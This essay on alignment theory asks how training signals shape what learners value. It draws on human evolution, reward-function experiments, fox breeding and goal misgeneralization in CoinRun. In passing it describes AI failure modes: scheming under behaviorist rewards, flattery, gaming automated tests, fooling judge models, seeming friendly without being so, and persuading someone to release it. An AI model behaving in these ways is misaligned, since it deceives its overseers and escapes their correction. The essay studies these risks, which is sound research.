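A commenter objected that human learning has no clear target. If human values are whatever humans learn, then finding that humans learned them shows nothing. Another commenter replied that the target is roughly the set of things that helped our ancestors reproduce, such as cooperation, sex and sugary food, and that people match it well. This reply comes close to choosing the target after seeing the result, an objection Tyre's critics also raised about social status. The dog example avoids this problem because we can observe a childhood with dogs before we ask what the adult values. But it shows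 only that values resemble rewarded experiences. How closely they resemble what a designer wanted depends on how well the designer chose the rewards.

### A designer called Ev

Byrnes uses the same comparison to reach a more worrying conclusion. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to the details of AGI. He replaces it with a story about Ev, a minor deity who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high genetic fitness.

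Ev first gives humans a brain that can learn throughout life. The brain needs rewards to learn from, so she adds innate drives, each for a sensible reason. She wants people to avoid injury, so she makes injury painful. She wants them to eat sugary food, so she puts a sugar detector on the tongue and makes the taste rewarding, especially when they are hungry. Then she tries out groups of humans in Africa, adjusts some details, and leaves them alone until 2025.

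Much of what she finds on her return surprises her. People care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo. Some dislike the drives she gave them and take drugs to change their appetite or attention. She gave them an urge to explore so that they would get to know their surroundings, but it now keeps some of them indoors exploring video game worlds. In Africa their behaviour had served their fitness fairly well, although none of them aimed at it. That they didn't aim at it mattered much more once they could remake their surroundings.

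Ev stands for the programmers who will build AGI, and a human lifetime stands for its training. Byrnes concludes that programmers might choose every reward carefully and still be surprised by the goals the system ends up with, especially if it can invent new technology.

The story removes some of the causes that Pope blames for the human drift. Ev has foresight, knows exactly what she wants and doesn't have to wait for useful mutations. But she still influences people only through the rewards she builds into them. In the earlier notation, she chooses *R* hoping it will lead to a high *F*, and each brain then learns from *R*. Programmers who train an AI on reward are in the same position, since gradient descent optimizes the reward they wrote down, which may not produce the result they hoped for.

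Byrnes took the story's ending from human history, so the story is not independent evidence that a designer would fail. He considers the objection that Ev was stupid and that programmers could foresee such surprises. He answers that some programmers will be careless too, and that ice cream and video games are obvious only in hindsight.

Byrnes concedes more about supervision. Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, whereas programmers can watch a system in use, inspect its workings and correct it. He says this makes a real difference, but doubts that people will be able to follow everything a system does once it is developing new ideas by itself. Testing it beforehand wouldn't give him much confidence either, because he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and still has little idea what humanity will do in the future.

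### Evolution's task without evolution's search

AI developers may even be worse placed than evolution in one respect. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), where RL stands for reinforcement learning, Byrnes notes that evolution found the brain's reward function by trying out variations over a vast number of lives. Developers can't practically repeat that search, because each trial would be a large training run and they might need millions or billions of them. They have to write the reward function themselves and can search only over a few adjustable numbers in it. He thinks nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would produce a kind AGI at even one setting of those numbers.

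So the nesting that Pope blames for the drift also allowed compassion to evolve. Byrnes thinks human brains choose actions by reinforcement learning and planning, which he expects to produce ruthless agents under ordinary reward functions. Yet most people are not ruthless all the time. *Reward Function Design* treats human social instincts as apparent proof that a better kind of reward function exists, and its companion essay, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, asks researchers to look for one.

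Byrnes has a suggestion about what sets the human reward function apart. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) uses "behaviorist" for rewards that depend only on what an agent visibly does or what happens around it, and not on what it is thinking. Byrnes says almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist, and argues that all of them will eventually lead to AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to do harm. In the earlier example of the child punished for stealing, her parents have to notice the theft to punish it, so the punishment fits "don't get caught" as well as "don't steal", whereas she can feel guilty even when nobody is watching.

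The human example supports the claim that a reward function can produce compassion. It does not show that programmers could find such a function, or that every behaviorist reward must fail. That last claim needs evidence from AI systems, because no human brain learns from behaviorist rewards alone.

### People do not simply want reward

A brain gets frequent rewards that act on it directly. If only indirect training and sparse feedback could stop a learner from valuing its training signal, people should want reward above everything else. As a counterexample, Pope describes a button that would stimulate a person's reward circuitry as strongly as possible but kill a family member she loves. He expects most people to refuse to press it.

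This is a thought experiment, but his prediction seems likely to be right. Pope counts it as a failure of alignment within human learning, because people in a new situation keep acting on values they learned earlier, even though this predictably gets them less reward.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner explains why this can happen. Suppose you go out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward, and your brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". Few of those thoughts were about reward, so the experience mostly makes you more inclined to see friends and eat pizza. You would be more likely to learn to seek reward itself if you had gone out thinking about how the pizza would stimulate your reward circuitry.

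The update rule for a single scored attempt fits this account, since the reward only scales the change to the weights and the network doesn't have to represent the reward. Turner proposes calling reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" suggests something the learner must want.

Turner's AI example is a robot whose trainer rewards it by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a bin. The rewards strengthen whatever computations get the trash there. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does and is able to press it. Its training has strengthened computations about trash rather than the button, and pressing the button would train it to keep doing so and neglect the trash. A robot that cares about clearing trash would therefore leave the button alone. Turner thinks people usually avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason.

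Some mathematical results seem to contradict Turner, because they prove that certain reinforcement learning algorithms find the behaviour with the most reward. Value iteration, for instance, estimates how good each state of the world is. If one state is extremely rewarding, the algorithm raises its estimates for the states that lead to it, then for the states that lead to those, and so on. If taking cocaine were that rewarding, an agent that followed these estimates would cross the world to do it. Turner replies that real agents do not meet the conditions of such proofs, since an agent that tried every action even once would quickly destroy itself.

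Turner also answers the argument that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce systems that want reward. He points out that evolution selected for fitness but did not produce people who want fitness. Turner's ideas helped Pope to dismiss evolution as a guide to AI values, but here Turner relies on the modest form of the argument from evolution, using it as a counterexample rather than a forecast.

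Turner later specified that his essay is about methods that adjust behaviour directly from reward, without a model that predicts what will happen. A system that plans by predicting its own future reward is a harder case for him, since it already represents reward and uses it to choose. He also accepts that some people value reward strongly and that many value it weakly. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, but he is unsure how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signals.

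Byrnes accepts that a trained system won't necessarily want the exact reward its programmers wrote, but he doesn't find this reassuring. If they reward an AI whenever its supervisor smiles, he expects it to want smiles rather than want to be kind. Smiles are easier to learn as a concept than kindness, come immediately before the reward, and match it more closely. A system that wants either the reward or the smiles may not care about the supervisor at all.

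### Values, rewards and fitness

The person who refuses the button shows a gap between her values and her rewards, whereas contraception shows a gap between values and fitness. Nesting can help explain why she doesn't want fitness, because her brain never received a signal that measured it. But her brain received reward signals all her life, and she still does not want reward above everything else. Her refusal is therefore better evidence about direct training than contraception is, and it suggests that even frequent, direct feedback need not make a learner want what the feedback measures.

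The two gaps do not necessarily add up to a larger failure. By refusing the button, she keeps a relative alive and stays free to look after the rest of her family. If she valued only reward, she would lose the relative and perhaps never leave the button. Her values therefore serve her genetic fitness better here than pure reward-seeking would.

AI developers may benefit from the same kind of gap. If their reward function is flawed, they should hope that the system learned to value the useful work it did in training and has no wish to exploit the flaw. But if the reward function captures exactly what they want, they would prefer a system that pursues it faithfully. Whether it is good that an AI does not value its reward therefore depends on what it values instead.

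In one online exchange, a commenter argued that both gaps should appear in AI. He compared machine learning research to evolution and the training loop to the brain's reward system, so what an AI values may differ both from what scores well in training and from what its makers were trying to build. His opponent expected the second gap to be much smaller in AI than in humans, because developers choose the training data and can decide how to reward each action.

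The two also disagreed about how much faster developers get feedback than evolution did. The first commenter estimated that evolution took about fifty years to get feedback, the time needed to count someone's grandchildren, while a developer's design cycle takes about five months, making developers 120 times faster. He added that an AI might do more thinking in those five months than a person does in a lifetime. His opponent answered that selection needs thousands of years to produce a noticeable trait in a mammal, so developers are at least ten thousand times faster. On either estimate, developers can revise their rewards much sooner than evolution could. But faster revision helps only with failures that appear within the cycle, and no one could have observed what people would do with cheap contraception before it was invented.

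### Caring about the far future

Frequent rewards might still explain why people want what they do, even if people don't want reward itself. A commenter on Pope's first post argued that fitness is very hard to instil as a value because its results are rare and mostly come after death, while food, sex, love and revenge bring repeated feedback within a lifetime. The commenter concluded that an agent built by evolution should expect to have values that are easy to learn, and took this as a sign that alignment should be easy.

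Another commenter suggested instead that evolution may have ended up with targets that were easy to instil and good enough, at least until processed food and birth control appeared. Evolution also had millions or billions of attempts, with little risk that any one would cause a global catastrophe.

He then asked about people who care about the far future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, seems to value avoiding "astronomical waste", the loss of the enormous number of good lives that would be possible if humanity settled space. Nobody can have learned this value by repeatedly experiencing the result, which would come long after everyone now alive has died. The first commenter answered that such goals come from culture, and that people took thousands of years even to develop the idea of a long future they might affect. The commenter added that developers could give AI systems long-range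 goals by training them to imitate the human thinking that leads to such goals.

That answer is plausible, but it weakens the original argument. If ideas and reasoning can lead people to value things that never rewarded them, frequent feedback does not confine values to what the feedback covered. Frequent rewards may still play a part, since someone who argues well for protecting future generations can win respect from friends and colleagues, and this may strengthen her concern. But that respect rewards what she says and does now, while what she comes to value may lie millions of years away. An AI could similarly extend a value beyond anything its training rewarded, in a way its developers might or might not welcome.

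### Language models learn differently again

A human lifetime may be a poor comparison for much of a large language model's (LLM's) training. A child who hears a man threaten his neighbour learns what to expect from him, but need not become more threatening herself. A network that learns to predict the man's words also becomes more likely to produce them, because its predictions are its output. In *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), Byrnes calls this profoundly unlike how brains work. His warning about reinforcement learning mostly excludes LLMs because he thinks they still get most of their abilities from imitation.

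He does not conclude that they are safe. Each training signal, he suggests, produces its own kind of bad behaviour:

- Imitating human text can reproduce any human vice, such as jealousy or spite.
- Training on people's approval encourages flattery.
- An automatic test encourages a system to pass the test by any means, whatever its makers intended.
- Approval from another language model encourages tricks that fool that model.

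Byrnes says language models are not his main area of expertise, and that he is classifying their behaviour, not any motives behind it. The scheme is still useful here because it traces differences in behaviour to what a signal measures. Giving the signal more often would not correct what it measures, since raters who like flattery would only reward flattery more often.

It is less clear how far imitation also determines a model's goals. Byrnes estimates that if reinforcement learning used half the computing power in training, it might still supply only 0.01 per cent of the information. A commenter under *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* replied that some bits matter far more than others, since a model needs many bits to store facts about the world but perhaps very few to change its goals. Byrnes broadly agreed but added that imitation can supply goals too. A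 model that has only learned to predict text may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once it can use tools, the same prediction can lead it to act.

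## When selection acts on the learner: evolved rewards and selective breeding

In human evolution, selection acted on people who also learned during their lives. Feedback was sparse, nobody had the concept of fitness, and there was no designer. Because these conditions occurred together, human evolution cannot show which of them led people to want proxies for fitness. Other cases still have selection acting on a learner but change the other conditions. In computer simulations, researchers can search for the rewards that make a learner fittest, and they can measure its fitness exactly. In selective breeding, a person watches how animals behave and decides which of them reproduce.

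### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which rewards evolution should build into an animal that learns. They treated this as a search problem. Take a learner that can work with any reward function *r* from some set, and a range of environments it might be born into. Living in one of them with a particular *r*, it produces a life history *h*, and a fitness function *F* gives that history a score. The optimal reward function is then

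*r*\* = the *r* that maximizes E[*F*(*h*)]

where E[ ] is the average over the possible environments and over luck within each life. This is bi-level optimization with a reward function in the place of the genome. *F* scores the whole life, including the mistakes the learner makes before it has learned anything.

One candidate for *r* is fitness itself. If fitness is the number of children, for example, the learner could get one point for each birth and nothing for anything else. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the optimal reward can never do worse than this fitness-based reward, because the search includes it. Their experiments test whether any other reward does better.

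### Hunger and thirst

In the simplest experiment, an agent lives on a 6 by 6 grid, which barriers with gaps divide into four rooms. In each life, one corner always has food and another always has water, but these corners differ from one life to the next. Eating stops the agent's hunger for a single time step. After drinking, it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat.

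The agent learns by a standard method called Q-learning. It keeps a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), one for each action *a* in each situation *s*, of how much reward will follow. After every step it updates one entry:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + 0.99 × the best *Q* in the next situation]

Here α is the learning rate and *r* is the reward just received. If only eating brings reward, the estimates for drinking stay close to zero until the value of food has spread back through the table, one situation at a time, from the food to the water.

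Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. The one that led to the most eating over a life of 75,000 steps was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. It penalizes thirst by 0.04 points per step, although thirst does not count toward the fitness score. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalized thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. When the penalty was too large, some agents drank so often that they ate too little.

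Rewarding fitness directly worked much less well. An agent that got a positive reward for being fed and zero otherwise did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that this agent explored too little. A small penalty for hunger slightly lowers the agent's estimate of every action it has tried, which pushes it towards actions it hasn't tried, whereas a reward of zero gives no such push. Fitness-based rewards that included this penalty did better, but many rewards that also depended on thirst beat them.

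### Playing with empty boxes

A second experiment produced something like curiosity. The agent had to open a box and eat at once, before the food inside escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life and contained food for the next 10,000. The best reward function penalized hunger less when the agent was beside a half-open box (−0.01) than otherwise (−0.05), so the agent spent the first half of its life running between empty boxes and opening them. It had therefore learned to open boxes by the time food appeared, whereas agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning about boxes then.

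Someone who watched only the first half would have seen an agent devoted to an activity that did nothing for its fitness. Whether that counted as drift depended on what the boxes would contain later.

The largest difference came from a world with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. Each time the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared in another corridor, but the agent could see it only by standing on the same square. The agent could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it couldn't remember which corridors it had already checked, so it expected food where it had found food before. Singh and colleagues report how many worms it ate on average in 10,000 steps:

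| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (the agent moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Best found: eating plus a bonus for actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating worms got stuck after about one worm and did far worse than an agent given no reward. The best reward weighted eating at 0.147 and novelty at 0.989.

### Proxies make up for a learner's limits

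Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute these results to the learner's limitations. In one experiment they let the agent see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. An agent that planned eight or more steps ahead behaved perfectly when rewarded only for eating, so no other reward could do better. An agent that did not plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. The novelty bonus helped between these extremes, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have.

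They conjecture that a learner without limits would gain nothing from having goals different from its designer's. Their other results fit this. When the agent could not see the worm, better memory would have made the novelty bonus unnecessary. With the bonus, the agent did about 65 per cent as well as one that kept track of the corridors it had checked.

Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument about people from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. Someone who fully understood how the world works would leave more descendants by wanting only descendants than by also wanting food and sex. Someone without that understanding does better by valuing these intermediate steps too. On this account, people today have motives suited to a learner who knows less than they do.

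In these experiments, nesting and a limited learner were enough to make a proxy the outer loop's best choice. This matters for the dispute about the human drift because the simulations lack two of the causes that critics of the comparison with evolution emphasize. The search had plenty of feedback, since a computer could score every candidate over many lives. The agents also did not lack the concept of what they were selected for, because they could sense directly whether they were hungry.

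Nesting alone was not enough to give proxies an advantage, since the advantage disappeared with an unlimited planner. The experiments also concern only the mismatch between fitness and rewards, not the one between rewards and what a learner comes to value. They are very small, and the researchers decided in advance which features a reward could depend on, so a search over combinations of hunger and thirst could not have produced a reward for friendship.

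### When the world changes

The optimal reward is optimal only for the environments used in the search. Suppose thirst stopped interfering with eating. An agent with the old optimal reward would keep leaving its food to get water, while an agent rewarded only for eating could learn to stay where the food was. The thirst penalty would have become harmful, much as a taste for sugar did when sugar became cheap. A new search in the changed environment would presumably drop the penalty.

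Some proxies, however, still work when the environment changes. Sorg and colleagues built a world with a dark room in the middle, where the agent's sensor couldn't tell two squares apart. An agent rewarded only for eating kept walking in and out on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best reward penalized places where the agent's predictions had been poor, so the agent walked around the room. They then used the same reward function in a world where a fan blew the agent off course. There the agent ate 0.078 worms per step, close to the 0.081 it achieved with a reward optimized for that world and more than twice the 0.034 it achieved when rewarded only for eating. The penalty still helped because it addressed a weakness of the agent that mattered in both worlds.

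A designer can also give a learner temporary help. Bonuses called "shaping rewards" speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best in the long run, and their influence disappears as the learner gains experience. Singh and colleagues argue that such bonuses are too weak for a learner whose limits are permanent, like the agent that forgets which corridors it has checked. That agent needs to value novelty for its whole life. But if inexperience is the learner's only limit, a designer need not leave it with a lasting desire for the proxy.

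### Evolving a concern for others

Each agent in these experiments lived alone. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used the same nested arrangement to test whether selection could produce rewards for helping others. Groups of five agents played one of two apple-collecting games. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so agents that pick everything at once ruin the orchard for everyone.

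Each agent's total reward was

its own apples, less any penalties, + *u*(how all five players are doing)

The second term came from a neural network with only fourteen adjustable numbers. Its inputs were either each player's recent rewards or the rewards each player expected soon. Evolution adjusted the fourteen numbers, along with a few settings such as the learning rate. Gradient descent on the total reward trained a much larger network to move, pick and clean. Unlike in biology, offspring also inherited what their parents had learned.

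Wang and colleagues varied how selection worked. When each agent had its own reward network and met partners at random, the evolved rewards did not increase cooperation in Cleanup and increased it only slightly in Harvest. Selection favoured the agents that collected most, and an agent that cleaned for others collected less. When the researchers grouped cooperative agents together, the evolved rewards led to a high level of cooperation, but grouping without evolved rewards did not help. In a third arrangement, all five players in a game shared one reward network, and selection was based on the group's total. This worked about as well as grouping cooperators, even with random partners.

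Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans became kind in large part because the genome is small. In this experiment, the inherited part of the motive was equally small in every arrangement, yet cooperation depended on whom the agents met and whose success counted in selection. That fits the explanation from social life better, at least in two simple games. However, sharing a reward network among all the players is a very strong form of group selection, and anything like it is rare in nature. The experiment also did not test whether agents that cleaned the water would help one another in other ways.

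### Foxes bred for tameness

A breeder adds something that natural selection lacks, a selector who looks at behaviour and wants a particular kind. The arrangement is still nested.

The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding farmed silver foxes for tameness in 1959, starting with 30 males and 100 females. Lyudmila Trut, who led the experiment after his death, described the selection rule in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). When a pup was one month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated this monthly until the pup was six or seven months old. Staff then graded the foxes, from a lowest class that fled or bit to an "elite" that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. They typically let no more than 4 or 5 per cent of males and about 20 per cent of females breed. They did not train the foxes and kept human contact short, so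 that any change would come mainly from genes.

Elite foxes made up 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation and 35 per cent in the twentieth. By 1999, after about forty years of breeding, the share had reached 70 to 80 per cent.

The feedback was sparse. Choosing one male in twenty is about 4.3 bits of selection, choosing one female in five is about 2.3, and the grade gave a fox's brain no information about which of its actions had been right. The breeders still got the behaviour they wanted. So neither indirect selection nor sparse feedback prevents a selector from producing a chosen disposition, provided the selector can observe it and animals differ in it for heritable reasons.

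The foxes came to want human company. Strictly speaking, the breeders selected for a high grade, and no fox wants that or a place in the breeding stock. Wanting human company was a proxy for the grade, and the breeders were happy with it because they cared about friendly foxes and used the grade only to find them.

In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Lord and colleagues criticized how others had used the experiment. They traced the founders to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century, partly for manageable behaviour. Trut had already acknowledged that the founders were tamer than wild foxes. The percentages therefore don't measure how fast selection can tame a wild animal, although they show that the line became much tamer.

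Lord and colleagues mainly criticized the claim, common in popular accounts, that selecting foxes for tameness alone also produced white patches, floppy ears and curled tails. They found that some of these traits were present in foxes before the experiment began. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence than it appeared to be that selecting for one trait produces unintended others, the kind of side effect that pessimists about AI fear.

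### Would humans bred for friendliness be friendly?

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for AI training in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks animal breeding is a better analogy. If people were bred for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), he thinks they would quite likely be friendly and corrigible "up through the current distribution of human behavior". If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly fail only at a level far beyond present human abilities.

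Christiano states this mostly without argument, but a standard formula from animal breeding supports part of it. The change in a trait's average over one generation is

*R* = *h*² × *S*

where *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the average and *h*² is the trait's heritability, the share of this advantage that their offspring keep. With the fox breeders' proportions, the chosen parents would score about 1.7 standard deviations above average. If the heritability of friendliness were 0.3, the average would rise by about half a standard deviation per generation. After ten generations the average person would be friendlier than almost anyone alive today, if heritability and variation stayed the same.

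However, the breeders are selecting for a high score. Suppose the score is the sum of two independent traits, being friendly and being good at seeming friendly, which are equally variable and heritable. Selection would then improve both at the same rate, and after ten generations each would have risen by about 3.5 of its own standard deviations. People would be much kinder, as Christiano expects, but they would also be much better at seeming kind, and the breeders would find it harder to tell who was. The model is invented, but it shows how his first claim can be right while the test that guides the breeding gets worse.

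His second claim depends on the breeders improving along with the people they breed. He also argues that AI training does not have to jump from low to high intelligence all at once, since developers can keep training a system as its abilities gradually grow. Natural selection also kept acting on humans as their abilities grew, but far too slowly to keep up.

Christiano does not conclude that AI is safe. In the same list, he says that training on a reward doesn't generally produce a system that wants the reward. He also says that a sufficiently capable system could score well with a very wide range of motives, because scoring well would preserve its influence. He is therefore using the breeding argument against the forecast drawn from human history, and he accepts the modest form of the comparison with evolution.

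A 2025 post on LessWrong uses dog breeding to develop the comparison. Breeders chose dogs for how they behaved around people, so it makes more sense to judge dogs by that behavior than by whether they maximize their own genetic fitness. By that standard they turned out fairly well, and most breeds hardly ever attack people without provocation. The post adds that a breeder can decide what to select for, whereas a person's brain will keep rewarding some kinds of cruelty and cheating whatever her parents want. It also concedes that a superintelligent dog might love its owners and still replace humanity with companions that suited dogs better. Breeding for good pets never tested what dogs would do with that much power.

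### Replies from the other side

*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* makes two objections to the breeding argument. People might learn to game the measures of friendliness, which could make the programme fail. It might also be much easier to breed friendly humans than to align AI, because friendly humans already exist and aligned superhuman AI does not.

The second objection is right about a limit of the fox experiment, since Belyaev's foxes already varied in tameness and selection mostly collected and combined that variation. But the objection proves less about AI than it seems to, because language models also begin with something to select from, the friendly behaviour they learned from human text. That text does not, however, contain any real example of a friendly mind far more capable than a human.

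A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speaking only for himself, replied with the example of tigers, which are bright orange because the deer they hunt can't easily tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see but left them conspicuous to humans. He argued that developers likewise select only on what they can check, so a system may turn out strange in ways they aren't looking at. Selecting among dogs is safer because the breeder starts with a familiar animal whose traits vary within known limits.

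He also cited bulldogs and pugs, whose flat faces make it hard for them to breathe. Breeders could hear their dogs struggling for air, and many went on choosing flat faces. These breeders wanted the wrong thing or didn't care enough about the side effects, whereas in the tiger's case the selector couldn't see the side effects.

A critic in the same discussion replied that developers have far more control than breeders because they can specify billions of examples of the output they want, while nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English. This is a strong argument that developers can shape behaviour precisely in cases they have thought of, but it doesn't address the tiger example, which is about cases they haven't anticipated.

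### What the missing breeder explains

Nesting explains why humans have motives such as thirst and curiosity. A learner with only one short life to work out how to survive does better if it values the steps along the way, even when the outer search is thorough and well informed. If a breeder had carefully selected our ancestors for maximum fitness, they would probably still have liked sweet food.

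The absence of a breeder better explains why those motives moved so far from fitness once conditions changed. A breeder who wanted people to keep valuing descendants could have selected for this, for instance by offering each generation a reliable contraceptive and breeding from those who refused it. Natural selection could not act on how people responded to contraceptives before contraceptives existed. Now that they are common, selection may well favour people who want large families, but only two or three generations have passed since the pill was introduced.

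The breeder in this example has to anticipate contraception before anyone invents it. A breeder who didn't could correct the problem only afterwards, but would still be in a much better position than Ev, the absent designer in Byrnes's story.

Correcting mistakes afterwards also requires the breeder to stay in control. The fox breeders could recover from mistakes because a litter of aggressive pups could not take over the farm. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* raises the worry that an AI system might behave well almost all the time but, at a critical moment, persuade someone to release it. Even if the next training update removed that tendency, it would be too late.

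## When training acts on the weights: what networks learn from sparse and dense signals

Evolved rewards and selective breeding both work through a separate learner, whereas direct training changes a neural network's own weights. Networks trained directly have still learned proxies from a single reward per attempt, so proxies don't come only from nesting. Corrections on every token have also changed behaviour that none of the corrections addressed.

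### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment much like the thought experiment about mazes with red doors. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, at the end of a successful run. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The levels otherwise varied, so the agent couldn't memorize a route. It saw only the image on the screen and learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that adjusts a network's weights directly.

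The agent became good at reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in the new conditions but gets little reward, because it acts as if it were pursuing something else.

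Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path τ. *p*agt(τ) is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals. *p*dev(τ) is its probability if the agent is a mechanism with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and *p*agt(τ) is on average larger than *p*dev(τ). In a small grid world, one agent kept walking to where its goal had been during training, and its path was about 8 million times more probable if it had a goal than if it had none. Another agent had memorized a route and got stuck when it started from a different square. Its path was more than ten times as probable if it had no goal.

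This definition concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't require the network to represent a goal or contain a planner. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not show whether networks learn optimizers of their own. The result is more useful here for that reason, because a proxy appeared without a genome and without any evidence of a second learner inside the network.

Success rates in CoinRun can hide the failure, since an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it jumped up and down at the end wall indefinitely, with the coin behind it on the left.

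### More feedback or more variety?

CoinRun combines direct training with sparse feedback, but denser feedback would not necessarily have distinguished an agent that seeks coins from one that runs right. Suppose the trainer had also given a point for every step that brought the agent closer to the coin. The agent would have received hundreds of rewards per level, each tied to one action. But the coin was always at the far right, so a step towards it was a step to the right, and both agents would still have earned almost the same reward.

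When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably in the test levels, and more random placement helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in it.

Varying the training data helped less in another game, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance improved, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner was no longer a perfect guide. So a little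 variety is not always enough, and developers have to know which feature to vary, as the researchers did here because they had deliberately fixed the cheese's location.

Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help improved its performance, but the methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask triggered requests only after the agent had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin.

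This bears on Pope's argument that humans couldn't come to value genetic fitness because nobody had the concept. Unlike fitness, the coin was visible in every training level, but the network apparently didn't form a concept of it because running right earned the reward without one. A learner can therefore lack the concept of its target even when the target is visible and training acts directly on its weights. Language models have an advantage here because they have already learned about honesty and harm from text.

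### Keys that open nothing

The closest match to the human taste for sugar comes from a game with keys and chests. The agent collects keys, uses each one to open a chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the proportions. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Sometimes it started trying to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory, in the corner of the screen, and kept trying for the rest of the game.

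Keys were scarce and useful in training, and the agent kept collecting them even when there were more than it could use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because keys come up more often than opened chests. They compare this to humans, who care more about food or love than about their number of descendants, and they cite Singh and colleagues' work on rewards for limited learners. But Singh's search gave its agents the proxy as a reward, while Langosco's agent got no reward for picking up keys.

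It can be hard to predict which proxy a network will learn. In another version of the maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding tests in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 tests. It had generalized by colour rather than shape, although the training data favoured neither.

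PPO does have one feature that resembles nesting. It trains an actor, which chooses the actions, together with a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow. The actor learns from whether things turn out better than the critic predicted. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to being at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through and kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. So the critic and the actor had learned different proxies for the coin, even though gradient descent adjusted both throughout training.

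### A flawed score and a wrongly learned goal

Training can produce a system that behaves badly in two ways that look alike from outside. The score may leave out something the developers care about, so the system learns to score highly in a way they dislike. Or the score may be right, but the system learns to pursue something that merely went together with a high score in training. Langosco and colleagues distinguish these failures by the system's score. A system that exploits a flawed score still scores highly, while one that has learned the wrong goal scores badly when that goal and the score no longer go together.

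CoinRun is a clear case of a wrongly learned goal. The reward, ten points for the coin, matched what the designers wanted, but the agent missed out on those points in the test levels. Human drift from genetic fitness has the same form. Selection acted on genetic fitness, and someone who uses contraception to avoid ever having children does badly by that measure, at least as far as her own offspring are concerned. A chatbot that flatters users who reward flattery is not a parallel case, because it does well on its score.

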